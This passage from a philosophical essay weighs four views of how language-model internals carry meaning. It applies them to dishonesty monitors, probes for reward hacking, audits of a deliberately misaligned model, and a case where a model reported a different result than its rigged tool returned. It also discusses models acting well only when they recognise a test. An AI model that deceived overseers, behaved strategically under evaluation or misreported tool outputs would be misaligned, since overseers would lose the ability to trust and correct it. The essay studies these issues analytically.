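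For a deflationist, the autoencoder's translations are glosses. Egan holds that we choose glosses to suit our purposes, but the autoencoder's glosses come from training it mainly to rebuild activations. If the same glosses turned out to be the best ones for auditing, predicting and repairing models, their dependence on our purposes would look less important.

Realists need a standard for a correct translation beyond accurate rebuilding of the activation. Both copies began by learning from summaries that another Claude model had written, so they may describe a state in familiar human terms that don't fit it. For Othello-GPT, a translator trained on ordinary summaries might have produced "black" where "mine" was correct. Pluralists must still explain which vehicle carries which claim, because the translator reads a whole activation at once and doesn't show this.

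In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators found its hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had translations of its activations into text, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, tools that produce such translations now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

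### Predictions that could separate the views

All four views can accommodate all four results, but each view makes a prediction that its rivals needn't accept.

| View | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Realism based on selection | A state develops in training because it helps with what it is for | Against a function of detecting injections; open for rhymes and validity |
| Eliminativism | Causal descriptions predict new cases as well as descriptions of content do | Good for injected concepts; weaker for the change from "reward" to "penalty" |
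| Deflationism | No single label for a state is best for every purpose | Plausible for validity; untested for translations |
| Pluralism | Disabling one use of a state leaves another largely intact | Partly confirmed for detecting and naming concepts |

The predictions are compatible, so several could be true of different states in the same model. Realists lack evidence that injected concepts have a function, but they could find such evidence for the rhyme state by studying copies of the model saved during training. They would need to find that the state developed as the model's verse improved and that erasing it made the verse worse.

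### Whether behaviour should come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who look inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions are starting in the wrong place. These researchers list the typical features of a belief, for example, and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede argue that the findings are too fragile to support this method, because a small change in the labels or context can change the result.

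Accepting something is different from believing it. A lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing that the client is innocent. Acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to be fairly consistent, so it meets many of the requirements for belief. We tell the two apart by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones can't easily detect this difference.

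Iwan Williams argued that the states behind a model's planned rhymes resemble intentions in some ways. For example, they concern words at least ten tokens ahead. But a rhyme the model doesn't choose can still influence the line, and Williams took this as evidence that the states lack the kind of commitment human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A. We would need to observe the model in many situations to tell whether it lacks commitment or has a backup plan.

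One proposal is to study behaviour across realistic conversations first, varying the prompts, available tools, earlier conversation and the model's training. The idea comes from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers first studied their brains using signals that covered the whole body. They learned that prey produces narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt. Testing those narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

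Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject. We can use this result to judge how far to trust a model after a long conversation, without deciding whether it has beliefs.

Friedman and Duede's argument is strong against calling a direction a belief, but weaker against claims about content, since a state can have content without being a belief. They also don't reject work on internal mechanisms, only the idea that it should be the largest part of the explanation.

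Putting behaviour first is a problem because mechanisms that produce the same behaviour in every case we've tried can produce different behaviour in a new one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It might have been willing to misreport what its tools returned, or it might have worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The translations suggested the second explanation, as did a separate analysis of which features influenced the output. The difference would matter for a calculation too hard for the model to do alone. A model that relied on its own answer would then have to use the tool's result, but one that was willing to misreport results might still misreport this one.

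Friedman and Duede could answer that we should give the model a harder calculation. That is a good test, but the idea for it came from looking at the mechanism. Some tests also can't settle the matter, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Friedman and Duede want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. But a test that the model recognises isn't a severe test of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. They acknowledge that models may behave strategically, and that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. This seems to undermine the case for putting behaviour first when the question is about hidden dishonesty.

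### What a dishonesty monitor must assume

Developers already use readings of models' internal states to watch for misconduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, below an AI reviewer and an investigating agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating at a task. The title's claim that models know they are cheating is much stronger than the claim that a signal accompanies cheating.

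Such monitors may soon matter more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there may be less text to check. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Suppose a shop uses a chatbot monitored by a probe that raises an alarm when the chatbot seems to be lying to a customer. Researchers built the probe from conversations in which they had told models to lie. The chatbot now falsely tells a customer that refunds aren't available.

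A realist who relies on the probe assumes that it detects a state with a content such as *what I am telling the user is false*, and that this content is the same in the shop as in the tests. If so, there is reason to trust the probe on subjects the researchers never tested, and it should not flag the chatbot's answer if the chatbot has the wrong refund policy and makes an honest mistake. The realist has to check the assumption again after any further training, because the training could change the state's function. The probes' poor results on Cooney's models show that the risk is real.

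An eliminativist need only assume that whatever raised the reading in the tests will also raise it in the shop. This assumption is weaker, but it gives less reason to trust the probe in new situations. The shop would need examples of lies about refunds, deliveries and whatever else customers ask about, or a detailed account of the mechanism showing why the results should carry over.

A deflationist would say the shop must decide what counts as dishonesty before it can measure the probe's error rate. If a customer has asked the chatbot to act out an argument with a rude shop assistant, its false statement about refunds deceives nobody. An alarm from the probe is then a mistake if the shop wants to catch deception, but correct if it wants to catch every statement the chatbot treats as false. The deflationist must still assume that the probe detects a real state that affects what the chatbot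 does.

A pluralist has to know under what conditions the reading indicates dishonesty, and whether those conditions still hold for the chatbot. After a long role play of the kind that reversed Gemma's factuality direction, the same reading might indicate something else. The shop would then need a way to recognise such conversations without relying on the alarm.

How much the shop must assume also depends on how it uses the alarm. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a human reviewer, the eliminativist's assumption may be enough, because the reviewer can catch false alarms. If the shop treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the chatbot is honest about matters nobody has tested, it needs something closer to the realist's assumption.
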